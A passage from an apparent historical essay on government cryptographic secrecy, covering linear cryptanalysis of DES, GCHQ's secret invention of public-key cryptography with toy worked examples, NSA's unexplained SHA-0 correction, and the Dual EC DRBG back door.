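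The distrust lasted as long as the secrecy did. In 1994, 17 years after the government adopted DES, Coppersmith wrote that one purpose of his paper was to dispel the belief in a trap door. NSA had evidence that might have persuaded some doubters earlier. Boak recorded in 1981 that the agency's director thought DES good enough to protect selected classified traffic as well as the unclassified data it was meant for. If NSA had known of a trap door, using DES for classified traffic would have been a considerable risk, since another country might have found it. But Boak's lectures were secret. In public, Inman called the charge that NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false", but didn't mention NSA's attempt to get a 48-bit key. When that attempt became public, his denial looked evasive, even though he was right about the S-boxes.

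The effect on research is harder to measure. In the 13 years after 1977, outsiders found no practical shortcut against full DES except the trick with flipped bits that halves a brute-force search. In the four years after 1990, they published two attacks on all 16 rounds, a new standard for judging S-boxes, and breaks of most of the rival ciphers. This suggests the field had been missing one central idea. But the field had also grown and had better computers, so some of the acceleration would have come anyway. The delay was probably shorter than 16 years, because a paper on differential cryptanalysis in 1975 would have had very few readers who could build on it.

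Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could decide again, he would worry less about protecting NSA's intelligence collection and would ask how quickly strong ciphers could reach the people who needed them. The theft of design data for the F-35 fighter had persuaded him that weak security outside government could do severe harm to the country.

### Linear cryptanalysis as a test of closed review

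IBM and NSA had checked DES in private against the attacks they knew. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published a new attack, linear cryptanalysis, which was an unplanned test of how well this had worked. The attacker looks for a group of message bits, ciphertext bits and key bits whose XOR is 0 with a probability noticeably different from 1/2. Each known message gives weak evidence about the key, which adds up over enough messages.

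Like differential cryptanalysis, linear cryptanalysis developed through attacks on FEAL. In 1992 Matsui and a colleague broke four-round FEAL with five known messages and eight-round FEAL with 2^15. Matsui's first attack on full DES needed about 2^47 known messages. By 1994 he had reduced this to about 2^43 and recovered a DES key in 50 days using 12 workstations. Differential cryptanalysis needs 2^55 messages if the attacker can't choose them, about 4,000 times as many. Coppersmith, who heard of Matsui's work before its publication, called it stronger than differential cryptanalysis because it uses about a tenth as much text and the attacker doesn't have to choose the text. He still considered it harder in practice than brute force, since the attacker would have to collect about 10^14 characters encrypted under the target's key.

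The IBM team had partly protected DES against this. Rule S-2 requires that no single output bit of an S-box be close to an XOR of some of the input bits. But an attacker can also use the XOR of several output bits, which S-2 doesn't cover. Coppersmith's stronger rule, S-2′, would require that the XOR of any group of output bits not be close to an XOR of any group of input bits. As far as he recalls, S-2′ wasn't among the design criteria.

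The omission matters most in S-box 5. Anyone with the published standard can check that the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, compared with about 32 in a well-balanced table. Matsui's attack relies on this imbalance. Testing an S-box for S-2 means checking 4 output bits against 63 groups of input bits, or 252 combinations. S-2′ requires checking 945. IBM's computers could easily have done this in 1974, so the designers probably didn't know they needed the test.

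Open review might not have found the problem sooner. Outsiders had the S-boxes all along, and Shamir pointed out the imbalance in S-box 5 in 1985, but nobody turned it into an attack for eight years. Critics of DES often found odd patterns in the S-boxes, and this was another they couldn't interpret.

The text of S-2 would have helped them interpret Shamir's observation. In 1977 NSA had confirmed only that no S-box was exactly linear or affine, and Biham and Shamir's list of known rules still gave this weaker version. Readers of the full rule would have learned that the designers also feared tables that were *nearly* linear, and a mathematician would naturally have asked why the rule applied to output bits only one at a time. Shamir's observation would then have looked like a violation of the rule's obvious extension.

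But IBM's team had the rule, the tables and 17 man-years of analysis, and apparently didn't take this step, so the idea can't have been very easy to find. NSA's cryptanalysts may have taken the step and kept quiet, but nothing in the record shows that they did. Open reviewers would also have had little time before the government adopted DES in 1977, and linear cryptanalysis took about three years to appear even after differential cryptanalysis had drawn attention to the statistics of S-boxes. Publishing the rules in 1975 would therefore probably not have changed the S-boxes in the standard, but it could well have brought the attack forward to the early or middle 1980s, when designers were still planning the ciphers that later proved weak.

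The gap in the rules weakened DES only slightly, partly because S-2 gave some protection and partly because the 56-bit key was always easier to attack. Coppersmith recommended that designers of future ciphers adopt S-2′ and consider larger S-boxes or more rounds. He could not explain what was wrong with S-2 until he was free to publish.

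## GCHQ's secret invention of public-key cryptography

Like IBM and NSA, GCHQ kept a cryptographic discovery secret, but it was a defence rather than an attack. Between 1970 and 1974, three cryptographers at CESG, GCHQ's codemaking branch, worked out "non-secret encryption", which outsiders rediscovered in 1976 and 1977 as public-key cryptography. It lets people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key.

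### The problem of delivering keys

With a conventional cipher such as DES, the sender and the recipient need the same key. They can't send it over the line they want to protect, because an eavesdropper would get it too, so somebody has to deliver it safely in advance. In a network of 1,000 users, giving each pair its own key takes 499,500 keys. Giving everyone the same key is much simpler, but a single captured copy exposes the whole network. Boak describes how NSA struggled with this in Vietnam, where it first let about 250 users of the NESTOR voice scrambler share a key, then 400, and eventually tolerated one network for aircraft over the whole country.

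According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), senior officers in the British armed forces expected key distribution to become a bigger problem as radios became small and cheap enough for every soldier to be in constant contact with his officer. Early in 1969 they asked James Ellis of CESG to look into the problem. Key distribution was already so expensive that saving even 10% of its cost would have significantly cut the military's security budget.

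Ellis at first saw no way to avoid the need for a shared secret. The recipient and an eavesdropper both receive the ciphertext, so the recipient must know something that the eavesdropper doesn't. It seemed obvious that the sender had to know it as well.

### Ellis's argument of 1970

Ellis changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from October 1944 about protecting speech on a short telephone line. In the scheme it described, the recipient adds random noise to the line while the sender is talking. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the recipient knows what he added and can subtract it. He makes this secret himself and never has to share it, even with the sender.

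Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, applied the same idea to digital messages. He treated a cipher machine as a huge look-up table that lists the output for every possible input. His system has three tables, M1, M2 and M3, and anyone may have copies of them:

1. The recipient picks a random key k, looks it up in M1 and sends the result, x, to the sender.
2. The sender looks up x and his message p together in M2, and sends back the result, z.
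3. The recipient looks up k and z together in M3, which gives him p.

This works because the tables are easy to use in only one direction. In a printed telephone directory, you can find a number from a name in seconds, but you have to read through the whole book to find a name from a number. An eavesdropper who has x and z must search either M1 for the k that produced x, or the part of M2 that belongs to x for the message that produced z. If keys and messages are 100 bits long, each search covers 2^100 entries in random order. The recipient doesn't have to search, because he chose k.

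Ellis anticipated the objection that this was cheating. The tables M2 and M3 would need 2^200 entries each, so he was allowing the users an impossible machine while denying the eavesdropper a smaller search that was also impossible. He replied that a table only defines what a machine does, and that some formula might give the same outputs without the table being stored. He had an existence theorem, a proof that such a system is possible in principle, but it did not show how to build one.

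Two of the three tables, M1 and M2, were easy to replace with real machines. Any good key generator could serve as M1. M3 was harder because it had to undo M2 for the person who knew k and for no one else. Ellis suggested looking for a process that could be reversed only by reversing some function, so that whoever already knew the function's input would have the advantage. He wasn't strong in number theory and left the search to others. Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, recalls that the chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but didn't know how to do it. Several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful.

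### Cocks's scheme of 1973

Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973 after studying number theory at Cambridge. About six weeks later his mentor, Nick Patterson, mentioned Ellis's problem as a curiosity. Cocks told Singh that he solved it in no more than half an hour. He started from the fact that two large prime numbers are easy to multiply but hard to recover from their product.

Cocks set out the method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* on 20 November 1973. Below, "mod 35" means the remainder after dividing by 35.

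1. The recipient picks two primes, P and Q, such that P doesn't divide Q − 1 and Q doesn't divide P − 1. He multiplies them and sends the product, N.
2. The sender turns his message into a number C smaller than N, calculates D = C^N mod N, and sends D.
3. The recipient finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by Q − 1, and a number Q′ for which Q × Q′ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by P − 1. He then calculates D^P′ mod Q and D^Q′ mod P. Only one number below N has both of these remainders, and that number is C.

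Suppose P is 5 and Q is 7, so N is 35, and the message is 2. The sender calculates 2^35, which is 34,359,738,368, divides it by 35, and sends the remainder, 18.

The recipient needs P′ and Q′. Since 5 × 5 = 25 leaves 1 when divided by 6, P′ is 5. Since 7 × 3 = 21 leaves 1 when divided by 4, Q′ is 3. He then calculates:

18^5 mod 7 = 2

18^3 mod 5 = 2

The only number below 35 that leaves 2 in both cases is 2, which is the message.

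The method relies on a theorem of Fermat's. Raising a number to the 7th power doesn't change its remainder on division by 7, and the same holds for every other prime. So 2^35, which is 2^5 raised to the 7th power, has the same remainder as 2^5. Raising 2^5 to the power P′ = 5 gives 2^25. Fermat's theorem also lets us subtract 6 from the exponent repeatedly without changing the remainder, so 2^25 becomes 2^1, which is the original message. The calculation for division by 5 works the same way.

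The number 35 is easy to factor into 5 × 7, but real users would choose enormous primes. Cocks estimated that an eavesdropper would need about N^(1/4) steps to find them. For a 200-digit N that is 10^50 steps, while the work for the sender and recipient grows only as the square or cube of the number of digits. Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factor, so users need a longer N than this estimate suggests.

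Cocks also pointed out that eavesdroppers could make as many matching messages and ciphertexts as they liked, because they too knew the encryption process. Unlike attackers on DES, they don't need access to the target's machine to do this, so the method has to withstand chosen-plaintext attacks.

### How it differs from RSA

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman circulated their method, now called RSA after their initials, in 1977. It also depends on the difficulty of factoring N. The sender raises the message to a power e, and the recipient raises the result to a power d, both modulo N. The powers are chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 24. If e is 5, then d is also 5, because 25 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 24. The message 2 is encrypted as 2^5 mod 35 = 32, and the recipient recovers it by computing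 32^5 mod 35 = 2. With these primes, e and d are always equal, but with large ones they normally differ.

Cocks's scheme is RSA with e fixed at N. Ellis thought the differences superficial, but choosing e can save the sender a lot of work. If N is 1,000 bits long, raising a message to the power N takes about 1,000 squarings and 500 other multiplications, while raising it to the power 3 takes one of each. However, researchers later found that very small values of e can be unsafe. Cocks's method of decrypting with P and Q separately is faster than the original RSA method, and RSA users later adopted it.

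Rivest, Shamir and Adleman also saw that their scheme could produce digital signatures, a use that the GCHQ papers don't mention. A person signs a document by applying their private exponent d to it. Anyone can check the signature with the public exponent e, but only someone who has d could have made it. Cocks's scheme could have produced signatures too.

### Williamson's two schemes

Cocks explained his method to Malcolm Williamson, an old schoolfriend who had recently joined GCHQ. Williamson didn't believe it. He broke the rules by taking the problem home and spent five hours looking for a flaw. He told Singh that he failed to find one and came up with another solution instead.

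*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 21 January 1974) describes a way to send a secret message without sending a key. It works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box and posts it, and the recipient adds his own padlock and posts it back. The sender then removes his padlock and returns the box, and the recipient removes the remaining one. Williamson used powers instead of padlocks, which can also be applied and removed in any order. The sender transmits the message A as A^k, the recipient returns A^(kl), the sender removes k to leave A^l, and the recipient removes l to recover A.

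He then found a simpler method that lets two people agree on a key instead of sending a message. Both know a base, say 2, and a modulus, say 11. One person picks 3 in secret and sends 2^3 mod 11, which is 8. The other picks 4 in secret and sends 2^4 mod 11, which is 5. The first person calculates 5^3 mod 11 and the second calculates 8^4 mod 11. Both get 4, because both results equal 2^12 mod 11. They can use 4 as the key for an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper has seen 8 and 5, but to find the key must work out which power of 2 gives 8 or 5 mod 11. Nobody has published a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large and well chosen.

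Singh doesn't distinguish between the two schemes and dates the key exchange to the five-hour evening, while Cocks dates it to the autumn of 1974. Williamson didn't write up the key exchange until August 1976.

### The secret dates and the public ones

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| A method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
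| Key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974; written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | None before the public work | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

GCHQ was about six years ahead on the general idea and three and a half years ahead on the factoring method. Its lead on key exchange is less certain. The only dated description is from three months before Diffie and Hellman's publication, and the earlier date depends on what Cocks and Ellis remembered. But Williamson's note of January 1974 already used powers in the same kind of arithmetic, so their recollection is believable.

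When Diffie and Hellman's first paper reached GCHQ in 1976, Ellis remarked that they had got to where he started in 1969. NSA soon recognised that the idea was no longer secret. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes an internal memorandum of 15 October 1976 by Andrew Arenth, headed "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". GCHQ kept its own role secret for another 21 years.

By 1984 GCHQ's managers were considering publication, partly to impress customers who knew the agency only by reputation. Richard Walton, a colleague of Ellis's, told Singh that the plan was dropped amid the uproar over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. In 1997 Cocks was due to give a talk on some unclassified work about RSA. If someone in the audience had asked whether he had invented RSA, GCHQ policy would have obliged him to lie, which the agency decided was ridiculous. Ellis died on 25 November.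 A message in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Blaze, 1997) shows that his account was on CESG's website by 16 December. Cocks gave his talk two days later.

### How well the claim stands up

In 1997, GCHQ gave weak evidence that it had secretly invented public-key cryptography. The agency put retyped papers on a website and wouldn't provide the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory" in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, because nobody could check whether GCHQ had improved the wording or the dates. The security researcher Ross Anderson also questioned the agency's claims.

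Diffie accepted them in substance. He had heard a rumour years earlier and visited Ellis in Cheltenham in September 1982. In Singh's version of the meeting, Diffie asked how Ellis had invented public-key cryptography, and after a long pause Ellis said that "you people did much more with it than we did". In the classified memorandum that Ellis wrote afterwards, he answered "Who said I did?" and revealed almost nothing. Ellis had good reason to remember it that way, because he was reporting to his employers on a meeting with someone who had no security clearance.

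NSA documents are better evidence than either recollection. Arenth's memorandum of October 1976, written before RSA existed, mentions Williamson's 1974 paper, and Arenth had no reason to invent a British discovery for a secret file. For the factoring method, the best independent source is Boak's text of July 1981, which an American declassification panel released in 2015. Boak told new NSA staff that a British colleague had put forward "the identical idea" five years before the outsiders. The five-year figure is imprecise, and Boak was writing after RSA had appeared, but like Arenth, he wasn't writing for the public.

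GCHQ finally released originals in March 2016. *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto* (Baker, 2016) links to two of Ellis's reports from 1970, and The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that the agency's director released them to accompany a speech at MIT. The scanned text of Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* closely matches the retyped version, apart from the word SECRET at the top and bottom of its pages. This answers Field's objection for the paper that began GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography.

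NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, written when the agency admitted the three men to its Hall of Honor in 2021, mistakenly credits Ellis with the factoring system that Cocks invented.

### Whether either agency used it first

There is no good evidence that GCHQ or NSA put non-secret encryption into service before outsiders published it. Cocks says that CESG looked into building it and preferred Williamson's method for engineering reasons, but that 1970s technology was inadequate.

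Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, was more optimistic. He guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key, and thought special hardware could reach telegraph speeds. The minicomputer would be too slow to encrypt a conversation, but 1,600 bits is enough for 28 DES keys. If his guess was roughly right, two fixed stations could have used the method to agree on keys in 1976, so slow computers are only part of the explanation.

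Schneier instead thinks the British never saw non-secret encryption as a way to manage keys, because armies distribute keys down a chain of command and soldiers don't need to talk securely to strangers. Ellis's papers contradict this. Key distribution was the problem he set out to solve, and in his 1970 report he called setting keys remotely a "very profitable use" for such a system.

Schneier is right that GCHQ missed digital signatures, and this mattered because CESG was worried about impostors. In a key exchange, an attacker who controls the line can agree on one key with each party, then read and pass on everything they say without either noticing. According to Cocks, Diffie and Hellman's first paper showed Ellis how to deal with this. Ellis wrote in December 1977 that many colleagues still feared impostors might make the method unusable, though GCHQ was by then considering possible applications.

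NSA was no keener. Boak wrote in 1981 that the agency had studied the British idea ever since learning of it and still treated that work as secret, but "did not leap to its adoption". His main reason was doubt about its security. Nobody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, but few people had ever had much reason to look. He also listed practical drawbacks:

- A sender couldn't decrypt his own message to check it.
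- A user who lost his primes would expose every message he had ever received.
- The key had to be about 1,000 bits long, even for a short message.
- One transmission error would ruin the whole message.
- Anyone could send a message and claim to be someone else.

Several of these problems matter much less if people use the method only to send a key for a conventional cipher. Boak saw this and thought the method might be useful for "resupplying conventional keys" among small groups. Williamson's key exchange would also have avoided the danger of lost primes, since both parties can throw away their secret numbers after each use. But Boak concluded that NSA wasn't ready to accept public-key cryptography "as a wave of the future".

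Outsiders built public-key systems sooner. Cocks dates experimental hardware at MIT and Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, to about 1980, and commercial products to about 1985. Schneier calls the 1980s STU-III secure telephone the first military device to use public keys. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that a leading American designer of arms-control equipment learned of the idea from *Scientific American* and began work immediately. By 1986, monitoring boxes around a Soviet nuclear test site used RSA. The people who built these boxes apparently hadn't learned of the secret work.

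Two claims credit NSA with inventing public-key cryptography first. Admiral Inman said that NSA had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but nobody has substantiated this. Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* presents a White House memorandum from the early 1960s, about locks on nuclear weapons in NATO, as evidence that NSA had the technique a decade before Diffie and Hellman. The memorandum concerns a need for locks, and a lock that opens with a code doesn't require public-key cryptography. Boak's text is evidence against both claims. The document was secret, so he could have credited NSA if it had invented the method, but he credited the British. He may not have been cleared to know, but the simpler explanation is that Inman was thinking of GCHQ's work.

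### Why GCHQ kept it secret

No public document records a decision to keep non-secret encryption secret, or the reasons for one. There are at least four possible explanations.

The dullest explanation is that GCHQ classified almost everything its cryptographers wrote. Ellis's report was secret even when it described only a machine that could not be built. In his 1987 history, he explained that cryptographers normally release their secrets only for historical accuracy, and only after someone has shown "clearly that no further benefit" can come from keeping them. Under this rule, work stays secret until someone makes a case for releasing it. This is the best explanation for the last 20 years of secrecy. By 1977 anyone could read about the mathematics in a library, and in 1987 Ellis thought it was time to tell the story, but GCHQ took another ten years to release it.

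GCHQ's habit of secrecy also contributed to its failure to patent the invention. In the early 1970s its managers ruled out a patent because it would have meant publishing the details, and because they doubted that anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent in 1976, Williamson wanted to go public to block them, but his superiors refused. Singh reports that they had begun to regret this by the early 1980s.

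Another possibility is that GCHQ didn't trust the method. Williamson began his 1976 paper by admitting that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He had no proof that the method was secure, and he had noticed earlier that an eavesdropper might be able to break his first scheme without solving the hard problem it seemed to rest on. Such caution was reasonable, since Ralph Merkle and Hellman published another public-key method in 1978, based on a different hard problem, and Shamir presented a way to break it in 1982.

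The agencies' doubts about public-key cryptography were a better reason not to use it than to hide it. Williamson wrote in his paper that he needed someone who knew more about number theory and the theory of hard computations, but he could ask only people with clearances. Boak complained that too few mathematicians had tried to factor large numbers, but this was also partly a result of secrecy, because they had little practical reason to try until RSA. The agencies' doubts lasted longer because the people best able to settle them didn't know about the question.

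GCHQ may also have feared what foreigners would do with non-secret encryption. NSA certainly did. In an internal article of 1979, the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler predicted that public-key products might be more secure than many devices then on sale, "further hampering" analysts who were already in difficulty. He worried even more that the rest of the world was learning about cryptography. Non-secret encryption would have been particularly unwelcome to eavesdroppers because it lets users agree on fresh keys over the line. An agency can read traffic protected by even a strong cipher if it steals or copies the keys on their way to the users, but it can't do this when no keys are delivered. This would have been a good reason for secrecy, but Kibler was writing at NSA after the idea had become public, and nothing shows that GCHQ reasoned this way in 1970.

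The last explanation concerns what the method would have revealed about codebreaking. Williamson took his hard problem from the study of cipher machines, many of which contained shift registers, circuits that step through a long sequence of states. Cryptographers already knew the "distance problem" of finding how many steps separate two states, and an eavesdropper on Williamson's method had to solve it. If GCHQ had recommended the method, foreign cryptographers could have inferred that its codebreakers had no fast solution. If it had published the method and then advised against it, they might have inferred that its codebreakers had one. Boak gave the same reason for refusing to say whether NSA could break DES.

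One hint that this mattered is the classification of Williamson's 1974 paper, which Bomgardner, following Arenth, describes as Top Secret, whereas Ellis's report was only Secret. But GCHQ may simply have thought a workable method more sensitive than a theoretical one. Cocks's choice of factoring would have revealed less about codebreaking, since existing ciphers didn't depend on it.

### A defence that teaches no attack

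Readers could have learned an attack from the design rules for DES, but not from Cocks's note. Someone who stole the note in 1973 couldn't have used it to read any message they couldn't already read. They could have learned which problem to work on to break Cocks's own scheme, but nobody was using that scheme.

Publication would still have made it harder for the agencies to intercept messages from any foreign user who adopted the method. Publishing a defence like this weakens an agency's existing capability without giving anyone else a new one, whereas publishing differential cryptanalysis would have weakened NSA's capability and also given foreign codebreakers a new one.

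The case for secrecy was weaker for non-secret encryption than for differential cryptanalysis, at least for anyone who cared about more than interception. Publishing an attack can hurt people who still use weak ciphers, but publishing Cocks's method would have harmed only those who wanted to read other people's messages. The only argument for keeping it secret, though a serious one, was that some of those messages belonged to hostile governments.

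The public also lost more from secrecy here than it did with DES. IBM could protect DES users without telling them how, but GCHQ couldn't have protected the public in the same way, because anyone who sends a message by Cocks's method has to know what to do with N. An agency could have hidden the method inside sealed military equipment, but strangers could use it only if it was public.

Even if GCHQ had published in 1973, the agencies would probably have lost their intercepts slowly. Commercial products arrived about eight years after RSA appeared, and widespread use came only with the internet in the 1990s. Earlier publication might have brought products a few years sooner, but slow computers would still have delayed them.

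## Two later NSA interventions in public standards

IBM and NSA hardened DES before the government published it, so outsiders never saw a weaker version. In 1994 NSA had to repair a standard that was already public, and anyone could compare the old text with the new. About ten years later, it supplied constants for another standard and wouldn't explain where they came from. Most cryptographers now think NSA chose them to give itself a back door.

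### A correction without a reason

NSA repaired the Secure Hash Standard, which NIST, the successor to NBS, had adopted in May 1993. The standard's hash function, SHA, condenses a message into a 160-bit digest. People can digitally sign the digest, which is quicker than signing the whole document. If someone alters the document, its digest should change and the signature will no longer match.

There are far more messages than digests, so some messages must have the same digest. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and a hash function is secure only if nobody can find one. A forger who could find collisions might prepare a harmless contract and a ruinous one with the same digest, get the victim to sign the first, and attach the signature to the second. With an ideal 160-bit hash function, finding a collision takes about 2^80 trials.

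On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that it would correct a "minor flaw" in the Secure Hash Standard. Researchers at NSA, which had designed the algorithm, had found the flaw while continuing to evaluate it. NIST expected people to keep using existing products until the correction took effect. Gillogly (1994) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list the same day under the title *Secure Hash Standard (SHS/SHA) Broken by NSA*.

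NIST published the change in July, in its *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994). It admitted that a "technical flaw" made the standard less secure than people had thought, but didn't describe the flaw. In 1995, the revised algorithm, SHA-1, replaced the original, now called SHA-0. *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) confirms that the government gave no details of the weakness.

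### What the rotation changes

SHA divides a message into blocks of 512 bits and treats each block as 16 words of 32 bits, W(0) to W(15). It expands these into 80 words, then runs 80 steps, each of which mixes one word into five 32-bit registers. NSA changed only the formula for the extra words, W(16) to W(79):

| Version | Formula for t = 16 to 79 |
|---|---|
| SHA-0 (1993) | W(t) = W(t−3) XOR W(t−8) XOR W(t−14) XOR W(t−16) |
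| SHA-1 (1995) | W(t) = S1(W(t−3) XOR W(t−8) XOR W(t−14) XOR W(t−16)) |

S1 rotates the bits one place to the left, so the leftmost bit moves to the right-hand end. Schneier (1994) pointed out in *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* that this requires one extra line of assembly language.

XOR works on each bit position separately, so in SHA-0, bit 1 of every expanded word depends only on bit 1 of the 16 message words, and the other 31 positions are just as isolated. If bit 1 of W(15) changes, W(18) changes because it depends on W(15), and W(21) changes because it depends on W(18). Both words change in bit 1 in SHA-0, but in SHA-1, W(18) changes in bit 2 and W(21) in bit 3, so the difference spreads across the positions as the expansion continues.

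### The attack of 1998

Four years after NIST's announcement, Chabaud and Joux, two researchers at a French military electronics centre, published an attack that depends on this isolation. In *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, they tracked the difference between two messages, as in differential cryptanalysis, and tried to cancel it before the last step.

Suppose the two messages' expanded words differ in bit 1 of one word. The difference enters the registers and would normally spread. The attacker can try to cancel it by changing bit 6 of the next word, bit 1 of the word after that, and bit 31 of each of the next three. If the additions and other nonlinear operations happen to act on these changes as XOR would, the registers match again after six steps.

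The attacker can't choose all 80 words freely, because the first 16 determine the rest. The pattern of steps at which he starts these six-step corrections must also obey the expansion formula. In SHA-0 he can look for patterns in a single bit position, which leaves only 2^16, or 65,536, to try. Chabaud and Joux found 128 that met their basic conditions. The best attack they built from these takes about 2^61 operations, half a million times fewer than 2^80.

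That was too much work for them to carry out, but they tested the method on simplified versions of SHA-0. They found a collision in one version in less than half a minute and in another after a few days. For SHA-0 itself, they made two messages collide after 35 of the 80 steps.

In SHA-1 the attacker can't work with a single bit position, as in SHA-0, and must look for patterns across the whole 512-bit block. Chabaud and Joux concluded that any usable pattern almost certainly has at least 100 starting changes, compared with a minimum of 27 in SHA-0. Each change reduces the chance of success by a factor of at least four, so the attack on SHA-1 would succeed less than once in 2^200 tries.

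The attack therefore works on the old algorithm but fails on the new one, and the rotation is the only difference between them. This is strong evidence that NSA's change was a genuine repair, and it suggests that NSA had found the same attack or a similar one.

Joux and three colleagues produced the first actual SHA-0 collision in August 2004, using about 80,000 hours of processor time. By 2008, researchers estimated that an ordinary PC could find one in an hour. Rijmen and Oswald's *Update on SHA-1* extended the Chabaud–Joux method to 53 of SHA-1's 80 rounds, and in 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced an attack on all 80 that needed fewer than 2^69 operations. The first actual SHA-1 collision came in 2017, so the rotation delayed this step by about 13 years. *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions* (2019) says that attacks on SHA-1 are still based on differential cryptanalysis.

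### How much the correction gave away

Anyone who read the July 1994 notice learned that SHA-0 had a flaw worth correcting, that it involved the message expansion, and that rotating each new word by one bit was enough to fix it. Instead of examining the whole algorithm, an attacker could look for ways to exploit the fact that bit positions stay separate without the rotation.

DES offered no such comparison. Biham and Shamir eventually made their own by weakening the S-boxes, but they already knew the attack.

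It is hard to say how much the hint helped. Chabaud and Joux mention the correction and a report that NSA had found a collision attack, but they don't say that the correction guided them. Wang found the same path of differences independently in 1997 by algebraic methods. Other researchers were breaking MD4 and MD5, the older hash functions related to SHA. The expansion kept those attacks from working on SHA, so a good cryptanalyst would probably have studied it even without the hint.

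The hint also left most of the work undone. A reader still had to invent the six-step correction, work out how often it succeeds, and find a pattern that satisfies all the conditions. Outsiders needed more than three years to do this, even with the flaw's location in print. The hint probably saved them some searching and gave them confidence that there was something to find.

The hint did little harm because NSA supplied the repair at the same time. SHA-1 became the standard three years before outsiders published an attack on SHA-0, and nine years before anyone produced a SHA-0 collision. Releasing a repair is more dangerous when users can't install it quickly, since attackers can study the change while the old version is still in use.

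Withholding the reason also made it harder for designers of other hash functions to learn from the correction. They could see that NSA disliked an expansion without a rotation, but couldn't tell what the rotation was supposed to achieve or how much protection it gave. They might copy it without knowing whether it was enough for their own design. Attackers, meanwhile, got a useful clue from the correction alone.

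The correction also led to speculation about NSA. Schneier thought the agency regretted releasing DES, because a generation of academics had learned cryptography by studying it. He suggested that NSA had therefore based SHA on MD4, an academic design by Ronald Rivest, to avoid revealing an algorithm of its own, and had skipped its usual long review. NSA announced SHA only two years after MD4 appeared, but claimed to have spent five years designing and analysing Skipjack. This explanation of the mistake is plausible, but Schneier also predicted that NSA would never release Skipjack, and the agency released it four years later.

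### How Dual EC could have a master key

Dual EC DRBG is a random-number generator that NIST standardised in June 2006. Such a generator stretches a small amount of real randomness into many numbers. It keeps a secret number, its state, which it updates as it runs and uses to calculate each output. Some outputs become secret keys, and others are sent openly over the network. Anyone who can work out the state from a public output can predict the keys that follow.

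Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how the designer could do this. The standard specifies two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. For this purpose, a curve is a set of points that can be added together, and sP means P added to itself s times. Calculating sP is easy, but finding s from P and sP is impractically hard. If the state is s, the generator does two things:

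1. It calculates sQ and outputs most of the point's first coordinate.
2. It calculates sP and takes that point's first coordinate as its next state.

Suppose the designer picked a secret number d and made P equal to dQ. From one output, he can recover the point sQ by trying at most 2^16 values for the 16 bits that the generator drops. He multiplies sQ by d to get dsQ, which equals sP. That gives him the next state, from which he can compute all later outputs.

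The same trick works with powers of ordinary numbers, like those in Williamson's key exchange. Suppose we use remainders after division by 11, with Q = 2, d = 3 and P = 2^3 = 8. If the state is 6, the output is 2^6 mod 11 = 9, and the next state is 8^6 mod 11 = 3. The designer sees the 9 and gets the next state by calculating 9^3 mod 11 = 3. Someone who doesn't know d would have to find which power of 2 gives 9, as an eavesdropper on Williamson's exchange would.

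Shumow and Ferguson noted in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* that some number d must connect the points P and Q, because of how NIST's curves are built. That number is a master key to Dual EC, whether or not anyone meant to create one. The standard's users could not tell whether somebody knew d, because a point chosen at random looks the same as one made from a secret d.

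### The warning of 2007

Several people noticed the problem before the public did. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially a public key made from a random private key. He said it could have been generated openly, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey was in a poor position to object, because in a draft he had marked the passage on Dual EC's security as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from NSA, among others.

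Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom also found the back door, and by January 2005 they had applied for a patent on using it and on avoiding it. The US Defense Department reviewed the application and recommended against a secrecy order. The full application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST issued the standard. Brown later said he had wanted to make the possibility public, "at first quietly". Hardly anyone noticed the application until December 2013.

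Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft made the warning public in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. That November, Schneier told people not to use the generator under any circumstances, in Wired's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2007). The generator was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and researchers had already shown in 2006 that its output was biased.

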